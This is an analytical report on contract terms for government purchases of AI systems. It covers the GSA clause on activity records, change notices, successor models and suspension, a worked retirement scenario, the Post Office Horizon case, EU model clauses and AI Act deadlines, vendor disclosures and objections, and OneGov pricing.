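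Trade secrets limit any of these requests. Crowell & Moring noted that the June draft exempted them from the documentation duties, and vendors will probably read such an exemption broadly. An integrator may have only what the developer publishes for all customers, though for a widely used model that may be quite a lot. The agency should list the documents it needs in the solicitation, while it can still choose a vendor that can obtain them.

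### Activity records for agentic systems

An agentic system carries out several steps on its own. The benefits assistant might look up a claim, search the rules, pass a calculation to a second model, draft the reply and put it in a queue for a caseworker. If the reply is wrong, its text alone may not show which step failed.

Paragraph (f) of the clause requires a summary of the intermediate actions, the model chosen at each step, the sources retrieved and the access that human reviewers had. The vendor must make the summary available through a documented programming interface, along with an audit trail for administrators. With these records, a caseworker could see if the assistant had retrieved the 2025 rules for a 2026 claim. The agency could then search for every other letter that relied on the same document.

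The clause includes a sensible warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", as quoted by Zava. The record can show that the assistant opened a document, but not why it ignored the third paragraph. The March draft's "reasoning steps" risked promising more than anyone could deliver, because a model's written account of its reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer.

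A more serious limit is that the duty applies only to the extent that the system performs and records these functions, so a vendor whose product logs very little has to provide very little. If a required capability does not exist at award, the vendor may develop it on a best-effort basis and offer an interim substitute. The integrator will normally have records of its own searches and routing decisions, but it may not receive logs of steps that the developer's service performs internally. Zava advises pulling one summary during the pilot to see what is missing. The agency can then list the missing items in the order, with a delivery date for each.

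### Notice within seven days

The vendor must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that increases bias in the outputs, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or reduces the accuracy of the outputs or the system's performance. According to Zava, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and what harm the vendor found. With that information, the agency can choose which letters to test again and which to recall.

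This duty covers changes made under the same product name, which are easy to miss. For example, a developer might adjust a model to give shorter answers, and the assistant might then start leaving the appeal deadline out of its letters.

The agency will often hear about such a change only after it has done damage. A vendor that tests rarely may take months to notice a problem, and the seven days do not start until it does. The vendor also has to judge whether the change is "material", a wording ACT objected to in its August comments on the June draft. A vendor and an agency could easily disagree about whether a fall from 95% to 92% in correct letters is material. The agency can settle this in advance by setting a threshold, such as a fall of two percentage points on an agreed test.

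A reseller adds another delay because it may not know that the developer changed anything until its own tests or customers reveal a problem. If the developer is a subcontractor under the clause, the integrator should write an earlier deadline into their agreement, perhaps three days, so that it has time to pass on the warning. The clause's separate 72-hour deadline for reporting a material violation gives the agency some leverage over a vendor that knew about a harmful change and didn't report it.

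### Access to the successor model

Developers regularly retire old models, and an agency can't tell from notice alone whether the replacement can do the agency's work. The clause requires vendors to make reasonable efforts to provide the successor, with documentation, alongside the old model before discontinuing or replacing it. The minimum overlap is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

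The overlap lets the agency send the same letters to both models on the same day. Otherwise it would have to compare new replies with old records, and could mistake a change in the benefit rules for a change in the model. The agency can also go back to the old model if the new one fails. Since developers choose their own version numbers, the order should define "major" by what changes. For example, a new base model could always count as major.

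The 30 days are not guaranteed, because the contractor only has to make "reasonable efforts" to provide them. Resale weakens the commitment further. When another company controls the retirement, the contractor only has to notify the agency within five business days of receiving that company's notice and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. The agency may get 40 days or 10. Zava would ask to see the developer's original notice alongside the contractor's proposed migration dates, which would at least show who caused a delay.

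### Suspension

The final clause reads, "The Government retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time." The June draft allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which might have led to disputes over whether there was a performance issue and who decided that the vendor had fixed it. The final version avoids both questions and has no efforts qualifier to weaken it. The right is equally effective against a reseller, because the agency can stop using the product without anyone else's help.

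In practice, the agency can use its right to suspend the assistant only if it can manage without it. Claimants will keep writing, and caseworkers who have relied on drafts for a year may need twice as long without them. An agency with no fallback might tolerate a fairly serious fault. The order should also specify whether the agency keeps paying during a suspension, since the right to stop using the system may not include the right to stop payment.

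### A replacement, day by day

On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, would retire on 30 November, and recommended a newer one. Suppose the model behind the benefits agency's assistant is retired with the same notice period in spring 2027. The agency bought the assistant from an integrator under a contract that includes the GSA clause. The agency has 400 test letters, 60 of them about overpayments, and sends about 200 real letters each working day.

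- **Monday 1 March.** The developer emails its customers that the model will retire on 1 May. The integrator receives the email, but the agency does not.
- **Monday 8 March.** This is the fifth business day, and the integrator's last day to pass on the notice. The agency now has 54 days. It asks for the developer's email, the successor's documentation and a date for access.
- **Monday 22 March.** The integrator has connected the successor to the agency's system prompt and document store. The agency runs all 400 letters through both versions. The old model gets 372 right and the new one 376.
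- **Wednesday 24 March.** Staff break down the results by subject. On overpayments the old model got 54 of 60 right and the new one only 45. It did better on everything else, which hid the decline. The agency sends the integrator a description of the fault and five of the failed letters.
- **Monday 5 April.** The integrator has rewritten part of the system prompt. The agency runs the full set again, because an instruction that helps with overpayments could harm other letters. The new model now gets 53 of the 60 overpayment letters right and does as well as before on the rest.
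- **Monday 19 April.** Caseworkers switch to the new model. For the first week they check every overpayment letter and compare the activity records with the sources the assistant should have used. The old model remains available as a fallback for 12 more days.
- **Saturday 1 May.** The old model retires.

The agency had 40 days with both models because the integrator worked quickly. That was more than the 30 days it would have expected from a vendor that controlled its own model. If connecting the successor had taken until 19 April, the agency would have had 12 days, and the integrator might well have argued that it had made its best efforts.

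The agency's own preparation mattered at least as much as the clause. Without the 400 letters, it would have had no tests to run on 22 March. Zava calls an evaluation window without a test suite "just a countdown". Where the agency keeps the letters matters too. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, a tool for running such tests, to close on the same day that Anthropic's model retired. An agency that had stored its test set only in such a tool would have had to move it while testing a new model. Storing the letters as plain files on the agency's own computers avoids this.

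Suppose the developer adjusts the new model on Monday 3 May, and it begins leaving out the appeal deadline. The integrator notices on 18 May and notifies the agency on 25 May, the last day allowed. By then the agency has sent about 3,200 letters over 16 working days. If it had run its own tests every Monday morning, it could have found the fault on 10 May, after about 1,000 letters. The notice would still help the agency work out which letters to correct, but weekly testing would have spared more than 2,000 claimants the wait for a correction.

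### What the agency gives up

Testing cannot rule out rare errors. If the 400 letters were a random sample of real ones and the assistant got them all right, the agency could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 3 in 400, or 0.75%. At 50,000 letters a year, that still allows for up to 375 wrong ones. Owning the model would not remove this uncertainty, but it would let the agency keep the version it had tested. An agency that rents access has to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes something.

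A testing right doesn't oblige anyone to fix the problems that tests find. In the example the integrator cooperated, but a less helpful one might have replied that 376 correct letters was an improvement on 372 and done nothing more. The contract needs a pass mark, preferably one for each important type of letter, and a remedy, such as a price reduction, if the system falls below it. An agency that owned the custom parts could also have changed the system prompt itself, so the two approaches work better together than their supporters sometimes suggest.

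Advocates of ownership have the stronger argument about old decisions. An agency with testing rights may be able to show a court the letter, the activity record and its test results, but it cannot run the model again after the developer has retired it. The final clause still requires the vendor to delete custom work at closeout, expressly including fine-tuned model weights. An agency that expects court challenges to old decisions should choose a model it can keep a copy of, or have a caseworker decide each claim and record the reasons, so that nobody later needs the model to explain the decision.

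## Data-access and audit clauses in Europe and in local government

An agency defending an old decision and the person challenging it both need the records behind that decision. The British Post Office's contract entitled it to such records, but only up to a yearly allowance. It took hundreds of people to court, often without looking at the records.

### The Post Office and Fujitsu

From 1999 the state-owned Post Office moved its branches onto Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and ran. Self-employed subpostmasters managed most of the branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally demanded the money from the subpostmaster. It also prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

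Fujitsu kept a detailed audit record of the transactions at every Post Office branch. The Post Office's investigators could not search this record themselves and had to send Fujitsu a request, known as an ARQ, for a particular branch and period. Witnesses told the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams that the contract covered a limited number of requests a year and that the Post Office had to pay for any more. An investigator who thought a case was already clear therefore had a reason to save the request for another one. Subpostmasters had no rights under the contract. If they suspected the software was at fault, they had to persuade the Post Office, which was accusing them, to request the data.

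In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Earlier in the case, the Post Office had maintained that it did not control Fujitsu's log of known errors. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. Josephine Hamilton, one of the 39, ran a village branch and had pleaded guilty to false accounting over a shortfall of about £36,000. The court saw nothing to suggest that anyone had obtained the branch's audit data at the time. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024. The first report of the Williams inquiry, in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives.

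The contract was not the main cause. The Post Office could have paid for more requests, and as a prosecutor it had a legal duty to investigate properly and disclose what it found. The Court of Appeal concluded that the Post Office knew there were serious questions about Horizon's reliability. But the quota and fee made checking the record an extra expense in each case, when it should have been routine. A better contract would have let investigators search the record directly at no extra charge and let the Post Office pass the results to the accused.

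### From Amsterdam to the EU model clauses

Amsterdam was among the first cities to write standard terms on what a vendor must reveal about an algorithm. Vendors usually object that their methods are trade secrets, so the city divided the information by what officials need it for. NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems* describes the resulting terms. In every purchase, the vendor must explain the system's purpose, how it was developed, what data went into it and what the vendor did about bias in that data. The vendor must also provide what the city needs to explain a result to the citizen affected, including the main factors and what would have to change to get a different result. The vendor has to show source code only in an audit, or if the city cannot explain a result without it.

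Under these terms, the benefits agency could explain the risk score to a claimant without showing any code. It could say that the score went above 80 mainly because a wage record was missing, and that the claimant could lower it by sending the record.

The Procurement of AI Community, a network of public buyers that the European Commission supports, based its *Draft EU Clauses* (2023) on Amsterdam's terms and acknowledges this in the document. According to Prinsen and Naves's *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems* (2023), the drafters reused Amsterdam's conditions on data ownership, audits and transparency and took most of the rest from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which was then still a proposal.

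The current text for riskier systems is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). A public body can attach this voluntary working document to its main contract, which must cover price, liability and the other usual matters.

The clauses give the buyer broad rights over data. The public body owns the datasets it supplies and any that the vendor creates or collects under the contract, including cleaned, labelled or merged versions. If the benefits agency's vendor merged the claim forms with the wage records, the agency would own the merged file and could demand it at any time in a common file format. (The separate EU Data Act covers moving a whole cloud service to another provider.) The vendor keeps its own training data but must hand over the latest version on request, unless an annex to the contract exempts it. Most vendors of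 large models will almost certainly insist on this exemption.

The vendor must also ensure that its datasets are representative enough for the intended use and take account of the place and setting where the system will work. This term is meant for problems like the one with FEMA's damage-assessment tool, which officials expected to do worse on images from unfamiliar regions.

The system must log events automatically. The vendor keeps the logs during the contract and hands them over at the end, but real-time access is optional. A public body that leaves out that option may end up in a position similar to the Post Office's, but it would owe no additional fee for work arising from the clauses unless the contract says otherwise.

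### What an auditor may do

Before delivery, the vendor must test the system against measures and thresholds that the parties set in advance. The public body can require the vendor to run these tests in the public body's own environment. The public body also receives the results, and the technical documentation must include signed and dated test reports.

After that, the public body may audit the vendor once per calendar year, and again whenever the vendor substantially modifies the system. It can send its own staff or an independent auditor. The vendor must supply information, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. If the audit report shows a breach, the public body sets a reasonable deadline for fixing it, and a vendor that misses the deadline is automatically in default. The public body may publish the conclusions.

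The public body pays the auditor and a reasonable fee for the vendor's costs, but it owes the vendor nothing if the audit finds a breach. This is sensible because it keeps compliant vendors from losing money on an audit without compensating those that broke the contract. A vendor cannot stop performing because of a dispute over the fee.

### The lighter version

The community also publishes clauses for systems that fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category but could still harm people. The Dutch version is the European Commission's *Modelcontractbepalingen voor overheidsopdrachten op het gebied van AI zonder hoog risico* (2025). These clauses keep nearly all the high-risk version's terms on risk management, datasets, documentation and logs. They leave out the formal quality management system, the conformity assessment before delivery, the terms for a public register of AI systems, and the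 whole audit procedure. The public body can still demand all the information needed to show that the vendor complies, but has no express right to interview staff or visit the premises.

The lighter version is stricter in two ways: the vendor must help the public body assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, and must help it explain individual decisions. Both duties are optional in the high-risk version, perhaps because the drafters expected the AI Act to cover them. Source code is an optional part of the explanation duty in both versions.

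| | High-risk clauses | Lighter clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Public body owns its data, including improved versions | Yes | Yes |
| Vendor hands over logs at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Real-time access to logs | Optional | Optional |
| Help with explaining a decision | Optional | Yes |
| Help with the rights assessment | Optional | Yes |
| Audit, with interviews and site visits | Yes | No |

A city that buys a chatbot under the lighter clauses could copy in the audit article, but only if it knew the article existed. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of procurement law, made this point about the 2023 versions and has a broader complaint about the 2025 ones. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he notes that the annex on accuracy contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. A public body that can write good accuracy requirements hardly needs the model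 clauses, while one that can't will probably let the vendor propose the requirements or point to a technical standard.

The complaint is fair for accuracy and security, where the buyer has to supply all the substance, but less fair for data and audits. A small town with no data scientists could use the articles on ownership, handover, site visits and deadlines largely as written.

### Duties under the AI Act

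The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, so a European version of the fraud score would probably qualify. The vendor, which the Act calls the provider, has to manage risks, govern its data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and assess the system's conformity before selling it. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended text of many of these duties.

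The public body is the deployer. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor the system's operation, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. It must also tell people when it uses the system in decisions about them and register its use in an EU database. Public bodies must normally assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

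None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for uses such as benefits now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the sections on both vendors and deployers. Systems on the market before the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

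Because of the postponement, a public body gets most of these protections before December 2027 only if it writes them into the contract. A five-year contract signed today would also run past both the 2027 and the 2030 dates, so it should state who pays to make the system comply. A buyer can't yet fill the blank annexes by citing official standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared when the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) was updated in October 2026, according to that page.

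Even when the Act applies in full, the public body will depend on the vendor for much of what it needs to comply, most clearly for logs. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* points out that the deployer has to keep logs only "to the extent those logs are under their control". If the fraud score runs on the vendor's servers, the agency may lawfully have no logs, and may then be unable to explain a decision or notice that the scores have drifted.

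| The public body's duty | What to add to the contract |
|---|---|
| Keep logs | Copies sent to the public body during the contract, at no charge per request |
| Monitor the system | Notice of changes and known faults, and the means to run tests |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights | The vendor's help before first use and after major changes |
| Explain a decision to the person affected | The explanation article, with a deadline for each answer |
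| Report incidents | A named contact and a time limit for the vendor's reply |
| Register its use | The details that the database requires |

The model clauses already contain wording for several of these, though some of it is optional. *Challenges in AI Public Procurement* suggests similar terms for the rights assessment, including continued monitoring, help with updates and, in some cases, access to source code for audits. Checking the agency's score for bias may also require processing sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments widened the legal basis for such processing.

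### Vendors' own reports in American cities

American cities have no equivalent of the AI Act and often have little bargaining power or technical staff. In 2023 a group of state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition to share tools for buying AI. Its best-known document is the AI FactSheet, which asks vendors 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, training data, performance and governance. The coalition also publishes a vendor agreement, a template of AI terms that a city can attach to its contract. The agreement matters more if something goes wrong, because a vague answer on a FactSheet isn't necessarily a promise. A city can give the FactSheet more force by making the completed form part of the contract.

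The FactSheet has spread quickly. More than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors use it, according to *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of what vendors write in it. The study drew on 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with 9 people from vendors and 10 from public bodies. Two researchers scored the FactSheet answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

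Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that its model was trained on "tens of thousands of images", without saying what they showed. Another 10 named the type of data but rarely said where it came from or whom it covered. A city could not have used such answers to judge whether the system had been trained on data like its own.

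The answers on performance were no better. In 21 of the FactSheets the vendor reported no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Vendors that did give numbers often left out what they had tested on. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None used a public dataset, so a city could not compare two products or repeat a test. Some vendors instead described business benefits, such as a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time.

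The interviews help explain why. The coalition publishes many FactSheets in a searchable registry, and vendors saw them partly as advertising. They also feared that competitors would read whatever they disclosed, either in the registry or through public records requests. Many had built their product on another company's model and did not know what data that company had used.

The 39 documents were voluntary and came from vendors that wanted to deal with the coalition. The scores measure how informative the answers were, not how good the products are. Vendors might well reveal more if a contract required the document and kept it confidential, as the EU clauses do. Kuehnert and colleagues leave open whether compulsory disclosure produces better answers, but it would not get them from a reseller that doesn't have the information.

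Fuller answers would not replace testing either. Suppose the vendor of the benefits assistant had truthfully reported 90% accuracy and described its test letters in detail. If those letters came from another state with different rules, the agency would know what to test, but not how accurate the assistant is on its own claimants' letters. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation with the vendor, and relying on pilots, system tests or independent audits to judge quality. Some of the officials they interviewed already treated a vague answer as a prompt for the next question.

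### Who does the testing?

Under the EU clauses, the vendor tests the system and the public body checks the vendor's work. The AI Act is similar, since most vendors of high-risk systems in areas such as benefits will assess their own conformity. A city using the FactSheet also relies on whatever tests the vendor has chosen to run and report. The GSA clause gives US federal agencies a larger role by letting them run their own tests on the live system, although the vendor has to make only best efforts to supply the tools. An independent tester is optional in all of these arrangements, and under the EU clauses the public body pays for one.

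Each tester can find things the others would miss. The vendor can examine its training data and try a new version before anyone else sees it, but it has an interest in passing. The benefits agency has the claims, the investigators' findings and the local rules, so it is best placed to discover whether a fraud score fails on seasonal workers. An outside auditor is worth the money when the vendor and the agency disagree, or when a city has nobody who can run a test.

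A European public body would benefit from adding the American right to test the live system. The EU audit article lists documents, interviews and site visits, but does not expressly let the buyer run tests such as sending the system 400 letters every Monday. American agencies could borrow the European thresholds agreed before delivery and the deadline for fixing faults.

Neither approach gives much help to someone in a subpostmaster's position. A system can pass every test on average and still be wrong about one branch in one week, and the person accused needs the records for that week. Of the terms in these documents, the EU explanation article comes closest to meeting that need. It requires the vendor to supply the technical information behind a particular result, but only if the public body requests it. The public body can then share the information with the person affected so that they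 can check the result.

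## The case for ordinary commercial terms

If a contract requires a vendor to explain individual results, keep logs and admit auditors, the vendor needs staff to do that work. It can add their wages to its price or decide not to bid. Defenders of ordinary commercial terms think officials underestimate these effects because they never see the bids that companies decided not to submit.

They also think the ordinary terms are better than officials assume. A company that sells one product to thousands of customers spreads the cost of developing and securing it over all of them. Some of those customers, such as banks and hospitals, have already bargained over confidentiality. When OpenAI first offered ChatGPT to federal agencies cheaply in August 2025, it said it already did not train its models on business customers' inputs and outputs, and that federal users would get the same protection. An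 agency on standard terms gets new features and security fixes when everyone else does. If it insists on its own version, it may get them months later and have to pay for the separate work.

### The commercial preference in law

Congress wrote a preference for commercial products into law in 1994, when the Defense Department was still having many ordinary goods made to its own specifications. Under the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, agencies must research the market before they set their requirements and, as far as practicable, buy commercial products that meet their needs. *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) relies on the Act's limit on special terms, under which agencies should add only clauses that the law requires or that match standard commercial practice.

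Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, relied on the Act when it sued the Army in 2016 over a plan to pay for the development of a new intelligence system. It argued that the Army had not properly checked whether a commercial product would meet its needs. The Court of Federal Claims agreed, an appeals court upheld the decision in 2018, and the Army chose Palantir's product the following year. The case concerned what the Army bought, not the terms of the purchase. An agency can buy a commercial product and still ask for an audit trail. Under the traditional FAR text, the contracting officer needs a waiver for any term that conflicts with customary commercial practice.

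President Trump strengthened the preference for commercial products and services in April 2025. Under Executive Order 14271, a contracting officer who wants to buy something non-commercial must justify the choice with market research and get a senior official's written approval. Executive Order 14275, signed a day earlier, ordered officials to rewrite the FAR and remove most of what statutes do not require. Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reports that the first batch of proposed rules covers matters such as competition, planning and protests. Agencies have adopted the temporary texts of the rewritten FAR in different ways. The Department of Commerce (2025) replaced 14 memoranda with a single deviation for the whole regulation.

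The same administration also told agencies, in Vought's memorandum, to demand more from AI vendors than most customers do. GSA had to reconcile the two instructions, and its first attempt gave much more weight to the memorandum. JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* described the March draft as a departure from GSA's efforts over about a decade to match commercial software terms.

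### What vendors objected to

Much of the industry's complaint is that GSA wrote the clause as though each agency had its own copy of a product. In a shared cloud service, one running system serves many customers, and its logs may mix their records. BSA, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Salesforce, warned that if technical records of an agency's use counted as government data, the vendor might have to separate, export and delete them on demand, which could mean rebuilding much of the service. BSA said the vendor could also lose records that help it detect intrusions.

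Ownership of custom work causes a similar difficulty. BSA gave the example of a company that improves fraud detection for all its customers and makes minor adjustments for one agency. BSA feared that, under the June draft's broad definition, the company might not be free to sell the improvement elsewhere. It might then build a separate product for the government and update it less often. BSA wanted government ownership to cover only bespoke work that the contract specifically funds. It also worried about menu commands such as "view status update", because the draft gave the government ownership of any "action produced by the LLM". A company's lawyers have to read the definition as written, even if an agency seems unlikely to sue over a menu command.

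BSA argued that summaries of a system's intermediate steps could reveal trade secrets, such as how the product chooses between models. That may be a large part of what a vendor sells if it doesn't train its own models. BSA proposed limiting the records to what an agency needs to investigate, secure and troubleshoot its own use. The benefits agency could probably accept that limit, since it mainly wants to find every letter that relied on an outdated document.

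The objection about resellers is the hardest to answer. A prime contractor can normally tell a subcontractor to accept the government's terms or lose the work. A company that resells a leading model has no such power over the developer, which has many other customers and may not know that the government contract exists. BSA uses the term "flow ups" for obligations that the reseller would have to impose on the developer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to protect contractors from liability when a model provider refuses to change its standard terms or disclose information.

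Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected to placing duties on publishers of open models who may never receive government data. Microsoft was also worried about the effects on open and third-party models. Each company has a point, but if GSA had accepted both Palantir's and Nvidia's arguments in full, the benefits agency would have had nobody to hold responsible when a resold model misread overpayment letters. If the contract omits that risk, the agency would bear it instead of the integrator.

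GSA is better placed than any reseller to get promises from the developers, because it negotiates with several of them directly. It could make one agreement with each developer that guarantees notice of changes and access to successor models, and that resellers' customers could also rely on.

Legal review of a new clause is a separate worry for smaller companies. A large vendor can spread the cost over hundreds of orders, while a ten-person company may have only one. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked for a phased start and lighter compliance duties. ACT's complaints about secret benchmarks and the word "material" also matter more to a company that cannot afford a dispute over either.

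BSA raised a legal problem that GSA cannot solve alone. Once the Defense Department publishes an official list of clauses, the defence act for fiscal 2026 will stop it from requiring any other clause in commercial subcontracts. Military and civilian agencies order from the same GSA contracts, so a vendor could owe different duties for the same product depending on which agency ordered it.

### What GSA conceded and what it kept

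| Subject | Term that vendors opposed | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities (March) | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign components | American systems only (March), then tests of foreign control (June) | Foreign-control rules remain, but vendors need not pass them down to fully open models or open-source components |
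| Vendor's own terms | The clause overrides them | Kept |
| Government's licence | "Any lawful Government purpose" (March) | GSA had dropped this wording by June |
| Cost of shutting the system down | No limit on the vendor's liability (March) | At most 25% of the affected order |
| Checks on subcontractors | Due diligence (June) | Best efforts |

GSA made its largest concessions where the drafts covered more than what the government was buying. A consulting firm that uses a chatbot internally to draft a report now generally falls outside the clause. But GSA refused BSA's largest request, an exemption for language models embedded in any commercial product or service. That exemption would have covered the benefits assistant and most other AI that agencies buy. The final text expressly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools, as Will reported.

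The clause still overrides the vendor's own terms. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it also overrides "click-wrap" terms, which a user accepts by clicking a button. Without this rule, a vendor could publish new terms that let it train on customers' data, and a caseworker might accept them while trying to open a letter. The Coalition wanted the clause to take precedence only on the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data. Under that proposal, a vendor's standard licence could have overridden the agency's right to test the system or to be told about harmful changes.

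The final clause suits shared cloud services fairly well. It excludes technical system-level information from the outputs the government owns, and it lets hosting, support and security companies handle government data as far as the work requires. However, GSA added a definition of "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. Even a seemingly technical record, such as a count of requests per hour, might reveal something about an agency's plans if the count doubles in the week after the agency changes its fraud rules. Vendors and agencies will have to work out whether such records are technical information or government usage context.

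The liability cap applies to decommissioning costs after the government terminates a contract because of the vendor's failure. On a $400,000 order, the vendor would owe at most $100,000 toward those costs. BSA had wanted vendors not to be liable for them at all, partly because of the undisclosed tests, but the cap at least lets a vendor calculate the most it could owe.

The open-source exemption is narrower than Nvidia and its allies wanted. In July more than 230 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter defending open-weight models. Few leading open-weight models qualify for the exemption, because most of their developers do not publish the training data. Ross Nodurft, who runs the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that the final clause contained many improvements but could still hamper companies that want to sell to the government.

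### Do demanding terms cost bidders or money?

Nobody has measured how the GSA clause affects bids or prices, and agencies have had to use it only since October 2026. BSA predicts that companies will leave the market but does not estimate how many, or what compliance would cost those that stay. The older evidence concerns government purchasing in general, so it is only indirect evidence of the clause's effects.

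A well-known 1994 study by the consultants Coopers & Lybrand and TASC examined ten defence contractors' sites and concluded that the Pentagon's regulations added about 18% to the contractors' own costs, excluding bought-in materials. Military quality standards and rules on disclosing cost data added the most. The study shows that regulation can be expensive, but it doesn't show that testing rights are, because most of those rules don't apply to commercial software purchases.

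For a 2017 report, GAO interviewed 12 companies about what deterred them from developing products for the Defense Department. The deterrents included government-specific contract terms and worries about intellectual property, along with slow contracting, unstable budgets and inexperienced staff. One company said a defence proposal had occupied 25 full-time employees for a year, compared with 3 part-time employees for two months on a commercial one. That difference mostly reflects the bidding process, which could remain just as slow even if an agency dropped every special data term.

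Losing a bidder may also matter less than it seems. *Winning by Default* (2022), by the economists Karam Kang and Robert Miller, examined federal contracts for information technology and telecommunications, many of which attracted only one bid. It concluded that extra bidders would have saved the government relatively little, partly because officials could negotiate away much of the seller's advantage. Another study, by Rodrigo Carril, Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Michael Walker, examined the effects of a rule that requires the Defense Department to advertise contracts above a certain value. Advertising brought in more bidders and lower initial prices, but also more cost overruns and delays after award. Neither study examined data rights or testing, but together they suggest that an agency shouldn't judge a contract term only by how many companies it deters.

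The largest AI developers, at least, stayed in the government market. OpenAI belongs to BSA, which warned in July that the draft would thwart the government's adoption of AI. On 10 September, GSA announced a new agreement with OpenAI that included a 50% discount and GSA's AI terms. Anthropic agreed to a new deal on 27 October, eight days after the clause became mandatory. These agreements are better evidence than BSA's prediction, but they come from the companies with the least to fear. Both companies make their own models, so they can keep promises that a reseller can't, and they are competing hard for government customers. The agreements don't show whether small integrators stopped bidding, which would not be announced in a press release.

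Agencies could learn what the demanding terms cost by asking bidders to price them separately. For instance, the benefits agency could request one price for the assistant and another for the assistant with full activity records. If the second were 3% higher, the records would probably be worth buying. If it were 40% higher, or no bidder offered the records, the agency would know before signing. The requirement for separate logs in a shared cloud might well be expensive, while a right to send 400 test letters should cost very little.

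### Access for a dollar

GSA's OneGov programme negotiates government-wide prices directly with software companies. In August 2025 it agreed three deals that were not available to other customers. OpenAI charged $1 per agency for a year, Anthropic also charged $1, and Google charged $0.47 per agency, according to Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026).

By September 2026 GSA put OneGov's savings at nearly $1.7 billion, of which $1.4 billion came from AI tools for about 3.5 million employees, or $400 per employee. As Token Runner notes, GSA calculated the savings against list prices, and nobody has audited them. If an agency received 10,000 subscriptions but would have bought only 500 at list price, it did not save money on the other 9,500.

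The prices were always temporary, and OpenAI's offer ended on 30 September 2026. Its replacement charges by use. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) sets out the terms, which run until the end of 2028. Agencies get a discount, pay no access fee and make no minimum commitment. OpenAI also promised "most-favored pricing", which generally means that a customer pays no more than comparable buyers, and must give GSA data on use and savings. These are hardly standard terms, and GSA could bargain for them because it represented a very large group of buyers.

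Anthropic's dollar offer ended a month later. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reported that agencies now get 40% off Anthropic's usage prices, also with no minimum. Google's price lasted longer. Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that it expired on Sunday 15 November and that GSA's website did not show an extension to 28 February 2027 until the following Tuesday. An agency relying on that page would not have known for two days what its AI cost.

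Paying by use is fairer to an agency that uses little, but it makes budgets harder to plan. The research firm Gartner, cited by FedScoop, blames vendors for not explaining clearly how they count and bill tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Suppose each of the benefits agency's 50,000 letters a year uses 10,000 tokens, at a list price of $5 per million. The year would cost $2,500, or $1,250 with OpenAI's discount. If a new version used three times as many tokens per letter, the discounted bill would rise to $3,750.

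Under usage pricing, the agency also pays for testing. Sending 400 test letters every Monday would increase its use by about 42%. That would add only $520 in this example, but with an agentic system that takes dozens of steps per letter, weekly tests could cost enough to become an obvious target for cuts.

Critics worry most about dependence. The Department of Health and Human Services gave Claude to all its workers in December 2025, while the dollar price applied. In October 2026, FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* reported that the department planned to give Anthropic a contract without competition before opening the work to rivals. According to Bruce (2026), in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*, the aim was to keep Claude running after the cheap deal ended.

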